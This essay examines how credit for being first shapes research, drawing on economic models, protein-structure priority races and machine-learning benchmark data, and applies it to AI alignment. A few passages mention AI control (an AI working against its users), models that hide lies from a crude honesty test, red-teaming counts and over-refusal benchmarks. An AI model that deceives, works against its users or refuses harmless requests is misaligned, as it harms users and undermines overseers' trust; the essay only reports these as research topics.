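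So the leader publishes. But if the second step goes three times as fast as the first and still earns 16 points, hiding is worth 26 points and publishing is still worth 24. Heesen finds that both scientists then hide their first steps. Neither benefits, since each expects 16 points at the outset, the same as if both had published, and the project takes longer. If the first step would take one scientist a year on average, the pair finish the project in 9.5 months, compared with 8 if they had shared.

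Heesen proves that credit-seekers will publish every step of a project if later steps never earn more credit for the time they take than earlier steps do. This holds for any number of scientists and steps, even if some scientists are much faster than others. Even scientists who choose by trial and error, occasionally switching between sharing and withholding and keeping the change if it earns more credit, end up sharing nearly all the time.

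That condition could easily fail in alignment. Suppose the first step is to define what counts as a model deceiving its developers, and the second is to build a benchmark that measures it. If the definition takes a year, the benchmark takes four months, and two teams are evenly matched, publishing early is worthwhile only if the definition earns at least one and a half times as much credit as the benchmark. If reviewers give most of the credit to whoever produces the score, a team with a definition does better to hold it back until the benchmark is ready. Conceptual work would still get done, but it would appear late and inside benchmark papers, so a count of papers would underestimate it.

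Forum posts help here because they let a researcher put a date on a step that no conference would accept. This works only if the people who award jobs and grants read the forum and credit whoever posted first.

Scientists who publish an intermediate result can still lose the bigger prize by doing so. Schawlow and Townes published the theory behind the laser and then seem to have lost the race to build one, partly because their paper spurred on other teams. Strevens also objects that credit for intermediate results does not encourage scientists to share material too small to publish, such as raw data and details of method. Heesen accepts that scientists share much less of this material and suggests giving credit for it too.

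### Would AI companies share?

A LessWrong post applied both models to companies racing to build AGI. It argued that Heesen's condition probably fails there because most of the reward, which for companies is largely profit, comes with the last few steps, so companies won't share by default. The author thought a contract like Strevens's might work if it covered only safety research. Sharing safety results shouldn't change who wins the race, so any company that cares at all about safety would have a reason to sign.

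The conclusion was tentative, and the post raised some of the problems. Leaders of successful companies tend to think they are ahead, and a team that thinks it is ahead has the least reason to sign the agreement. Some safety results would also help a rival build a better product, so companies would be tempted to break the agreement and somebody would have to enforce it. The second problem seems more serious. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safety result and a selling point, so the companies would have to agree on which results count as safety.

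The argument is also about companies, whose researchers may have their own reasons to publish, as the inventors of the transistor at Bell Laboratories did.

### Hiding dead ends

In Heesen's model, scientists always finish the project eventually, so they never discover that an approach doesn't work. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, examine what competitors do when they make that discovery.

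Two episodes from mathematics illustrate the difference between open and secret work. In the Polymath Project, Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to use his blog to work on an unsolved problem and share their false starts, and 27 people solved a more general version in 37 days. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing. Fermat was a far harder problem, so we can't learn much from the comparison about how much time openness saves. But because the Polymath participants shared their false starts, nobody had to repeat a mistake that someone else had already made.

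In Akcigit and Liu's model, two firms start on a risky line of research that leads either to a large prize or to nothing, and they learn which only by doing the work. A safe line offers a smaller, certain prize. The firms see each other's successes but not each other's failures or current work.

A firm that hits a dead end switches to the safe line without telling its rival, because the news would bring the rival there too. Suppose the safe prize is worth 1 and the firms are equally fast. If both start on it together, each expects 0.5. If the rival must first discover the dead end itself, which takes as long on average as winning the safe prize, the firm that kept quiet expects 0.75, assuming the rival doesn't give up early. Both firms strictly prefer to hide a dead end unless the safe line offers no prize at all, in which case they have no reason to hide it.

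When failures stay secret, the second firm carries on with work that the first already knows to be useless. Less obviously, firms also abandon ideas that would have worked. Suppose a firm gives a risky line of research a 50% chance of success and thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival has an answer by now. If rivals announce only successes, silence should lower the firm's estimate to 29%. If they announced failures as well, silence would mean only that the rival was still looking, and the estimate would stay at 50%. In the model, the slower firm always gives up first. An alignment researcher who hears nothing about a promising training method for two years could make the same mistake and conclude that other people must have tried it and failed.

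Heesen can therefore be right about successful steps and Akcigit and Liu about dead ends. A researcher who publishes either kind of result gives up a lead over rivals. A successful step earns credit in return, but a dead end usually earns almost none. In the example with the safe prize, credit of 0.25 for reporting the failure would make up for the lost lead. Without that credit, the same ambitious researcher would publish successes early and never report failures.

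Researchers can also leave failures unpublished when nobody is racing, because reporting them earns no credit. Rewarding those reports would help in that case too, but reducing competition to be first would not.

Akcigit and Liu propose a third party that collects payments from the firms in advance and pays them for revealing dead ends promptly. In their model, a firm that reaches a dead end knows for certain that it is one. When an alignment method fails, it is often unclear whether the idea was wrong or the team carried it out badly. A funder who paid for failures without checking them could end up funding small, uninformative studies like those in Tiokhin's simulation.

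Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, are more sceptical of mandatory disclosure. In their model, firms have separate evidence about the same risky project and race to invest in it first. If the firms are evenly matched and the winner takes all, disclosure does not change overall welfare, because the race uses up all the gains with or without it.

An earlier version, *Negative results in science*, applies this to research and finds a case for secrecy. Someone who can't see a rival's evidence worries that the rival is holding back because of bad news, and so gathers more evidence before going ahead. A planner who mainly wants to avoid bad projects would welcome that caution. The paper concludes that policy should first deal with winner-take-all competition, and regulate transparency only once competition is mild enough. The case for secrecy matters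 most where acting on a false positive does serious harm, for example if a company relied on a safety method that didn't work. It is weaker when the main loss is wasted effort, as when a student spends six months on an approach that three other groups have already abandoned.

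## What data on real priority races show

Some of the most direct measurements of how much researchers lose by coming second are from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same structure, usually by the same method of growing the protein into crystals, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Journals require nearly everyone to upload their structures to one public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

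### Finding the teams that lost

Teams that lose a race are hard to count because they may drop the project and never publish a paper on it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found them by using the deposit and release dates in the archive. Scientists deposit a finished structure at about the time they submit a paper on it. The archive keeps the data secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If there is still no paper after a year, the archive releases the structure anyway.

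If two teams both deposit a structure of the same protein before either structure is released, each must have finished without seeing the other's answer. Hill and Stein counted these cases as races, won by the team whose structure was released first. They treated two proteins as the same if at least half of their amino acid sequences matched, and they excluded races in which the two releases were less than two weeks apart. That left 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

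The economists argue for winner-take-all credit because the second team may have copied the first. The deposit date also removes this doubt, so people in this field could in principle check the dates and share the credit more evenly.

In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data on an enzyme complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine published its structure in *Science* in June, and Leiden published its own in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* in August. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

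Comparing winners with losers measures the effect of losing only if stronger teams don't usually win. Stronger teams do win slightly more often. About 28% of winners came from a top-50 university, compared with 22% of losers, and teams in Asia lost more often than they won. But the two sides' structures were almost equally good, and the teams' past records predict only about 6% more citations for the winners. Luck seems to matter a lot, because crystals fail and reviewers are slow. Adjusting for the differences between teams reduces the estimated citation gap only from about 25% to 21%.

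The order of release matched the order of publication in 83% of the 99 races for which Hill and Stein (2024) had both dates, according to their online appendix. If credit depends on who publishes first, using release order to identify the winner makes the measured penalty a little too small.

### What the second team loses

About 88% of winning projects led to a published paper, and scooped projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to do so. Scooped projects were also nearly 20% less likely to reach a top-ten journal, and they received 21% fewer citations over five years. At that rate, if the winner gets 100 citations, the loser gets 79, or 44% of the pair's total, so the split is far from winner-take-all.

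Most of the citation gap comes from where the papers appear. When both teams published in ranked journals, the scooped paper got 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrinks to 4% once Hill and Stein adjust for the journal. Of the scooped papers that appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90% were already under review when the rival's structure came out, and about 60% had already been accepted. This suggests that top journals rarely accept a paper once their editors know another team was first, though the evidence is indirect because rejections are confidential.

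The size of the loss depends on how late the second team is. Papers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's were cited just as often, while those about eight months behind got half as many citations. (Some of the slow papers may have been slow because something was wrong with them.)

Reputation matters about as much as priority. Hill and Stein classed teams as high or low reputation by predicting each team's citations from its past record and university. Between evenly matched teams, the winner got 55% of the citations. A high-reputation team that beat a low-reputation one got 65%, but a low-reputation team that beat a high-reputation one got only 46%. The better-known team therefore got more citations even when it lost, an example of the Matthew effect. Two standard measures of quality showed little difference between the teams' structures.

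The consequences for careers are harder to interpret. Five years after a race, scientists on the losing team were 6% less likely than the winners to still be depositing structures, and 2% less likely to be publishing in the life sciences at all. Among newcomers, meaning people within seven years of their first publication, losers were 12% less likely to publish anything further. Losers and winners showed no clear difference in the number of papers they wrote, but losers got 20% fewer citations for their later work, and losing newcomers got 34% fewer. A rough calculation suggests that people leaving could account for most of the newcomers' citation gap, since someone who stops publishing gets no citations for later work. Over ten years the effects are smaller and too uncertain to say much about.

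The stakes of losing a race look modest for an established scientist, but if one loss makes a newcomer more likely to leave research, a PhD student has more at stake than the 21% citation gap.

### Teams that find out earlier

In the races above, the losing teams had already finished their work when they were scooped. Hill and Stein also looked at 1,778 projects in which a team had collected its X-ray data but hadn't deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams changed their plans while they still had time. Compared with teams scooped after depositing, they took 1.4 years longer to finish, put more structures into the paper, and were less likely to use the word "structure" in the title and more likely to use "function", "mechanism" or "analysis". They also used the winner's structure to help solve their own.

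The papers from beaten teams that kept working received 28% fewer citations than the winners' papers, so the extra work didn't make up for the lost time. This figure excludes teams that gave up at this stage, because they left no deposit. Still, the second paper was less of a duplicate, because the team had moved from reporting a protein's shape towards explaining what the shape does. Something similar could happen in alignment if a team beaten to a new benchmark decided to work out why models fail on it. That would shift a little effort from producing scores towards explaining them, but only among people who had already set out to produce the scores.

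### What scientists expect

Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 authors of structural biology papers and got 822 replies. They asked each author to imagine having just finished a very promising project, and then to imagine that a rival had published first in *Science*. The last column of the table covers the real races most like this scenario, in which one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the losing team learned early that it had been beaten.

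| | Authors' guess | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that a scooped project gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the first row by the last shows that the authors in effect expected scoops at this stage to reduce a project's citations by about 16%. The actual reduction was about 1%. They were also too pessimistic about which journals would publish scooped work, although losers in the most similar races did end up in much lower-ranked journals.

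Part of the gap may come from the survey itself. Only 9% of those invited replied, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to answer. Respondents may also have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein, the only kind detectable in the archive. Even so, these effects would have to be large to turn 8% into 27%. In an interview with Kellogg Insight, Hill said that scientists think the consequences of being scooped are "catastrophic when they're probably not".

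*Competition in Science* (Hagstrom, 1974) reported that more than 60% of a sample of American scientists had lost a race to publish at least once, and that about a third were concerned about losing one in their current work. Young scientists and those who had lost before worried more. The 60% can be consistent with Hill and Stein's 3% because the risk accumulates across projects. Someone who completes 30 projects with a 3% risk on each has about a 60% chance of losing at least one race.

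*For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared surveys of biologists, mathematicians and physicists from about 30 years apart. Secrecy had increased, most of all in experimental biology, where by 1998 only 13% of scientists felt safe discussing ongoing work with everyone else doing similar work. Secrecy was most closely related to fear of being beaten by other scientists. Scientists with industry funding were also more secretive, though those who collaborated with industry were less so. These are correlations, but they are a reason not to blame companies for all the secrecy in a field with many company ties.

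Hong and Walsh also describe a case in which scientists suspected a rival of deliberately misleading them. During the race for better superconductors in the 1980s, the physicist Paul Chu submitted two papers that gave a key formula with Yb, the symbol for ytterbium, instead of Y, for yttrium. The wrong formula leaked, and Chu corrected it just before publication. Some who had followed the leaked formula accused him of planting the error. Chu said it was an honest mistake, but others in the field said they would have understood if he had done it on purpose.

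### Faster and worse

The model in *Race to the Bottom* predicts that scientists rush their most promising projects most. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted how highly cited the structure would be from facts already known, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions are rough, and explain about 18% of the variation in how the papers ranked by citations.

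The measures of quality are much more reliable. They include how sharp the X-ray data are and how well the model fits data the scientist set aside for checking. A team can score well by doing careful work on a boring protein, so unlike citations, these measures separate quality from importance.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were in races about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, out of nearly two years, and the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality gap also appeared among projects from the same lab, so careless scientists choosing exciting proteins can't fully explain it.

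Difficulty seems to explain little of the quality gap between promising proteins, which may be harder to solve, and unpromising ones. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. A better test compares ordinary labs with the structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that solve proteins to fill gaps in the archive. Only 19% of the consortia's structures appear in a paper, compared with 83% for other labs, so the consortia have less reason to care about being first. The two kinds of group did about equally good work on unpromising proteins. Quality fell in both as potential rose, but it fell faster in the ordinary labs. The difference amounts to 0.4 standard deviations in quality and more than four months of working time.

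So competition seems to explain a little more than half of the original quality gap. The rest may be because promising proteins are harder, or because the consortia are somewhat competitive too, in which case 0.4 is too low.

Protein structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others but were hardly any worse, which fits less neatly with the idea that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein explain this by saying that scientists react to the rivals they expect, and that whether a rival actually turned up is a poor guide to what they expected. That is plausible, given how badly biologists misjudge their chances of being scooped. But it means the evidence for lower quality comes much more from proteins that are likely to attract rivals, such as human ones, than from the races themselves.

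A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning the level of competition at random. Hill and Stein told some scientists to imagine that almost certainly nobody else was working on a similar project, and told others that another team almost certainly was. Among 309 structural biologists, the first group expected to take 17 months to finish and the second 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an overall index. Competition may really have little effect on care, or the scientists may have described themselves as more careful than they would be. Hill and Stein got 8,237 responses in all, from fields that included ecology, optics and social psychology but none in computing, and the effects were mostly in the same direction.

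When the first version of a structure was poor, later teams made up about three quarters of the missing quality. But they usually had to start again with new crystals, at around $120,000 a structure, and the first improvement took three years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

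The low figure counts only the about 19,000 repeats that fully restored the lost quality, at a low price each, while the high figure counts all 54,816 repeats at twice that price. The high figure probably overstates the cost of racing, since scientists can have other reasons to solve a protein again and better equipment would have made some repeats worthwhile anyway. Neither figure includes the cost of the delay to people who need sharp structures, such as drug designers.

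### From proteins to alignment

Hill and Stein list three conditions another field would have to meet to show the same pattern. Researchers would have to agree on which projects are promising, and losing a race would have to leave them worse off. Quality would also have to come from steady work, because stopping early might do little harm if quality came from sudden breakthroughs. They expect the pattern to be weaker where researchers are trying to open new lines of inquiry.

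Some alignment work meets these conditions fairly well. If several teams run the same well-known safety test on a new model, they all know the result will get attention, and an extra month of checking would improve it. Conceptual work fits them poorly because several frameworks can earn credit at once. *Scooped!* makes a similar point about economics, where several papers on the minimum wage can appear close together without scooping one another because they use different methods and settings.

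The protein data therefore apply best to the kind of work that the priority rule is hypothesised to favour. They are a reason to expect researchers to rush benchmark papers, but much weaker evidence that conceptual papers go unwritten.

Preprints change when teams learn they have been scooped. About 80% of the structural biologists in the survey said they rarely or never circulate a preprint, so a rival might publish during the months their finished work stays hidden. A machine learning team can post a paper the day it is ready, which nearly eliminates that delay. More teams will then learn they have lost while they are still working, like the biologists who went back and broadened their papers. Teams still have just as much reason to hurry to finish.

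The penalty for coming second may be smaller on forums than in journals. In biology, rejection of the second paper by journal editors seems to account for about three quarters of the citation gap, and no editor can reject the second post on LessWrong. But the forum penalty could be larger than the 4% this implies. Biologists find papers through journals, so a paper in a good journal gets read even if it came second, while forum readers who have seen one post on an idea may skip the next. Scooped protein papers also got fewer downloads and Twitter mentions, which may be closer to the kind of attention that alignment researchers compete for. For work submitted to NeurIPS or ICLR, where reviewers look for novelty, the penalty could be more like the one in biology.

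Rushed work will be much harder to repair in some parts of alignment than in others. Hill and Stein contrast protein crystals with the work of Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If Sibley had rushed out a survey of half as many species, anyone could have added the rest without redoing the first half. A rough forum post is like the bird survey, while an experiment that needs an expensive training run is more like a crystal. For people who think advanced AI is only a few years away, a three-year wait for a sound version may matter more than the money spent on redoing the work.

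Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish without competition. The custom makes sense in Hill and Stein's model, because most of the uncertainty lies in getting the crystals, and a second team adds little after that. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Alignment researchers who mostly know one another could try something similar for long experiments, but they might not be able to sustain it with so many newcomers arriving.

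A study like *Scooped!* would be difficult to do in machine learning, because a preprint's date shows when a team went public, not when it finished. Hill and Stein mention an alternative from Michaël Bikard's work, which is to look for pairs of papers that other authors often cite together. This method needs no special archive, but it misses the researchers who lost most, those who gave up or whom nobody cited.

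The archive also leaves out teams that never get usable crystals, because they have nothing to deposit. These data therefore can't show whether competition keeps failures unpublished. Nearly every project in the archive also has the same kind of goal, so Hill and Stein couldn't observe scientists choosing between quick, measurable problems and slow conceptual ones. Hagstrom comes closer to that choice, finding that competition led scientists to change specialties as well as to keep secrets. If alignment researchers respond in the same way, crowding around benchmarks might push some of them towards neglected conceptual problems, as in Kitcher's model, or just on to the next benchmark.

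## What publication records and venue rules show about benchmarks

Unlike the protein archive, publication records in machine learning show which kinds of problem researchers chose, and conference rules show what they could expect to get published. Neither is much evidence of why they chose those problems. Most counts also sort papers by topic, which makes it hard to tell how many have a score as their result.

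### How a score settles who was first

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a field that treats high-scoring models as the state of the art and uses leaderboards that encourage competition. A reviewer can judge a new method by comparing two scores and two dates. To judge a new definition of deception, the reviewer has to follow the argument, think of counterexamples and search for earlier versions of the idea.

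Leaderboards also replace one big race to be first with a series of small ones. Once one team proves a theorem, no other team can be the first to prove it, but a team beaten to a benchmark record of 71% can add a trick, reach 72% and claim a new record. The smaller races probably make each loss matter less and give people a reason to keep entering.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six big AI conferences for "state-of-the-art" and its variants. These terms appeared in 33% of 8,576 papers in 2021 and 29% of 20,610 papers in 2025. At the three general machine learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, the share stayed at about a quarter over that period. The number of papers using these terms has roughly doubled, but only because the conferences have grown.

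A phrase count is a crude measure. Some abstracts mention the state of the art without claiming to beat it, as when a safety paper reports that state-of-the-art models fail a test, and others claim a record in different words. Oh's study also covered only accepted papers, and rejected papers would be needed to find out whether reviewers favour these claims.

Many of the records may not mean much. Suppose a benchmark averages five tasks, and a new model scores 10 points higher than the old one on the first task and 2 points lower on each of the others. Its average is 0.4 points higher, so it takes first place despite losing on four tasks out of five. (These numbers are invented.) Oh looked for this kind of problem on ten public leaderboards, comparing the top models in pairs, and called a lead fragile if it failed any of three tests:

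- The lead had to be more than a fifth of the typical variation between tasks.
- The leader had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the ranking had to require removing more than a fifth of the tasks.

The share of fragile leads ranged from 39% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, to 75% on a benchmark for forecasting time series. On MMLU the top two models were 0.08% apart, and leads were most often fragile among the top ten, where people are most likely to claim a record. A model can therefore rank first on a leaderboard while scoring almost the same as its competitors. Oh partly blames reviewers who keep asking for comparisons with the current best method, but doesn't measure how often they ask.

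### What the venues accept

The main conferences accept papers without a record score. At NeurIPS, the "Concept & Feasibility" type is for ideas too big to validate in a single paper. But NeurIPS (2026) sets a high bar for significance and originality for both that type and "Negative Results", and expects most submissions to come in under "General". The descriptions of the theory and applied types don't mention a high bar. A sound but unspectacular conceptual paper is therefore harder to get accepted there than a benchmark paper of similar quality, though there may be a good reason for this, since anyone can have an untested idea.

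NeurIPS and ICML also have separate tracks for position papers, which argue for a view about what people should do. NeurIPS (2026) asks for novelty, rigour and significance in these papers, as it does elsewhere, but allows a wider range of methods and judges significance by different criteria. The tracks seem to publish mostly proposals for changing current practice. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) classed 70.5% of the NeurIPS papers it studied, and 79.2% of those from ICML, as "reformist". A new account of what it would mean for an AI to be honest could fit these tracks poorly, because it might not recommend any action.

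Another kind of rule reduces the pressure to publish first. In recent years, NeurIPS and ICLR have told reviewers to treat papers from the last few months before the deadline as concurrent work, which authors don't have to compare with their own. This resembles the scoop protection that reduced the pressure to rush in Tiokhin's simulation. The rule applies only to reviewers, though, and readers on social media can still give all their attention to whoever posted first.

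In October 2025, arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post preprints, announced that its computer science section would take position papers and surveys only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review, partly because it was receiving so many AI-written submissions. A team with a new benchmark can still get a public date on the day it finishes, while a team with a position paper may have to wait months for one or post on a forum instead. The rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers, so it shouldn't affect a conceptual paper built around a theorem.

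### Ideas whose value appears later

*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument that all this does harm. It borrows the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later became useful for another. For example, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become useful for a new purpose, but only if somebody preserves them while they look useless. The paper argues that judging research mainly by benchmarks makes this less likely, and it calls the resulting loss an "exaptation tax".

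They see the tax working in three ways. Benchmarks favour people with computing power and engineering support, so researchers from other traditions gradually leave. Benchmarks also make new approaches harder to try, because a newcomer has to compete with methods that others have spent years tuning. And any benchmark reflects what people know how to ask for now, so it can't reward an idea for solving a problem that nobody has posed yet.

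The paper argues that this matters more for safety than for capability. Whether a system is aligned depends on standards that people have to work out by deliberating and haven't yet agreed on, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging. Decades of experience gave researchers some confidence that higher capability scores meant real progress. Nobody has established the same for alignment scores, so a field that settles on one too early may get very good at the wrong thing.

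The evidence is mostly historical:

- Researchers tried translating with neural networks in 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014.
- The method for training neural networks called backpropagation first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors, and reached most AI researchers only in 1986.
- The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, made no claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, now called NeurIPS.

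These cases support the argument less than they appear to. The conference accepted the 2014 paper, so its reviewers recognised a good idea without a record score. Neural translation also had to wait for better computers and more data, and the authors themselves say that benchmarks eventually proved its worth. Backpropagation spread before benchmarks took over AI, by the authors' own dating, so benchmarks can't have held it back. That case does show that researchers can't always say in advance what their field needs.

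All of these ideas also eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the ones that didn't, and compare themselves to conservationists, who protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. They also cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers that found topic diversity had stopped growing. But they allow that computing costs, industry's role and agreement on what works could all have contributed, so the size of the tax is unknown.

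Their argument is also about reviewers' preference for high scores, which doesn't depend on rival teams. The priority rule may even help a little, because the people who published in 1997 keep their claim however late the idea proves useful, though that does little for someone who needs a job in 1999.

### What alignment researchers publish

The most careful count for the years before 2025 is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). It covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted into nine approaches. Better use of human feedback made up 39% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability 24%, and safety evaluations, which check whether a model has dangerous abilities, 11%.

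The newer and much broader *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, lists a year of papers and forum posts under about 70 research agendas. In 2026, a public tracker used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by their titles and abstracts. The model labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

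| | Three companies, 2022–24 | *Shallow review*, 2025 | Three conferences, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 | 202 | 657 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 9 | 183 | 341 |
| Theory | no such category | 65 | 27 |
| Control | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| All safety papers | 80 | about 700 | 2,328 |

(The groupings only roughly match. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The conference figure for theory covers only agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is. Control means getting useful work safely out of an AI that may be working against its users.)

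The *Shallow review* lists nearly three times as many evaluation outputs as theory outputs, and the gap is much wider in the conference papers, as the hypothesis predicts. But interpretability outputs outnumber evaluations in every column, and much of that work involves no competition for a score. The counts also don't separate benchmark papers from other work. The largest group under evaluations in the *Shallow review* is 57 red-teaming outputs, many of which demonstrate a failure without providing a test that others can run, while some interpretability papers do introduce benchmarks.

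The count also depends heavily on the source. The *Shallow review* found 22 outputs on control in a single year, while the three conferences accepted nine papers on it in eight years. Someone who looked only at the conferences would conclude that alignment researchers had almost no interest in control.

The *Shallow review* has its own biases. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry. According to its *Methodology* page, the team included about 700 of more than 2,000 links, one piece of work can appear under several agendas, and the team mostly captured "things you can write a paper on already". The review is therefore most likely to miss early-stage conceptual work. One reader complained that it gave made-up titles for all three of their group's outputs, although the links were right.

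Even a perfect count wouldn't show that credit caused the pattern. Companies need evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, and would pay for them even if nobody got credit. Testing a finished model is also far cheaper than training a new one, so a student with a small budget may have few other options. Only some problems have a clear next step. If a theory paper takes three years and an evaluation takes six months, equal numbers of people working on each will produce six times as many evaluations.

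Delaney and colleagues explain their figures by companies' incentives to improve their reputation, comply with regulations and make their products more useful. Human feedback, their largest category, fits this explanation well, because training on it makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. They suggest that interpretability suits academics partly because it lends itself to papers. This is closer to the hypothesis that credit for being first shapes research, but a topic can be easy to publish on even if no one is racing to publish first.

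Changes in venue rules would give better evidence than publication totals. If many more people submit conceptual papers now that NeurIPS has a paper type for them, expecting too little credit probably held some of them back before, though some authors will only have relabelled papers they would have written anyway.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

If benchmarks attract researchers, it matters whether a higher score means a safer model. Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as tests of general capability. A developer could therefore set a record on one of these benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

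Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this more broadly, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They reasoned that two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure different things. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings.

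Safety benchmarks often failed the first half of the test, because those meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, or bias, frequently ranked models differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others that had the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to score worse. But benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) seem to measure something distinct from capability. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, as one would expect if developers are trading caution against helpfulness.

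BBQ is an example of how a bias benchmark can end up measuring reasoning. In one type of question, a model is given only the information that Maria and John both often go to the gym, then asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias result when they release a model.

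Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. If so, a record score on one bias benchmark is a record for something much narrower than bias.

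Benchmark studies that test only a few models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of 0.85 between one safety measure and MMLU across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety measures also disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18. The benchmarks still ranked models differently, so a developer could choose the one on which its model looks best.

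### The case for safety benchmarks

A few years ago, some people in the field worried that AI safety had too few benchmarks. Like the critics of benchmarks, they started from the fact that researchers go where they can earn credit. They argued that outsiders won't work on a vague problem that their own conferences don't recognise, but may do so once it has a test and a score to beat. Benchmarks could reach people whom arguments about catastrophe don't, including researchers in China, and could get companies competing to look safe. They also let funders see which methods work and give auditors firmer evidence than a company's assurances.

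Many more outsiders now publish on AI safety. Five of the nine safety papers that the tracker found for 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Nobody has shown that benchmarks brought the newcomers in, and chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people in the same years, which gave researchers many other reasons to take an interest. Judging by the totals, the newcomers have also gone into interpretability and training methods.

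Supporters also point out that building a benchmark is very different from topping one. Building one takes conceptual work, such as deciding what it means for a model to believe something before measuring its honesty. It is also risky, since a few benchmarks get most of the citations and the rest get hardly any. If they are right, the priority rule may encourage too many entries on existing benchmarks and too few attempts at new ones, and a count that put both under "benchmark papers" would hide that imbalance.

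Supporters of benchmarks accept that benchmarks go out of date and that a crude honesty test might favour models that are good at hiding their lies. But they argue that flaws are easier to find in a bad benchmark than in a bad principle. For example, anyone can run BBQ on 53 models and compare the results, which is how Desai and colleagues could show that its accuracy score is closely related to reasoning.

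## Why alignment researchers say they choose the problems they do

Several alignment researchers have publicly explained why they think the field works on the wrong problems, and others have defended the field. They mostly cite funding, ability and status, and hardly mention the fear of being scooped.

### Searching under the streetlight

In December 2024 the independent researcher John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post that compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy and neglect the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given in the post and tries to explain how it happened.

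The explanation starts with two imaginary newcomers, each with a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows even when people have no reliable way to check. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, though it is hard to tell whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

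Researchers can end up concentrated on easy problems even if nobody prefers them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 newcomers start on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one. In any six months, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second produce something to show, and funders drop everyone else. If luck in one half-year doesn't carry over to the next, 32 people are left on the easy problem after a year and two on the hard one. Longer grants would help a lot, because if funders waited the full year before judging anyone, 48 and 18 would be left.

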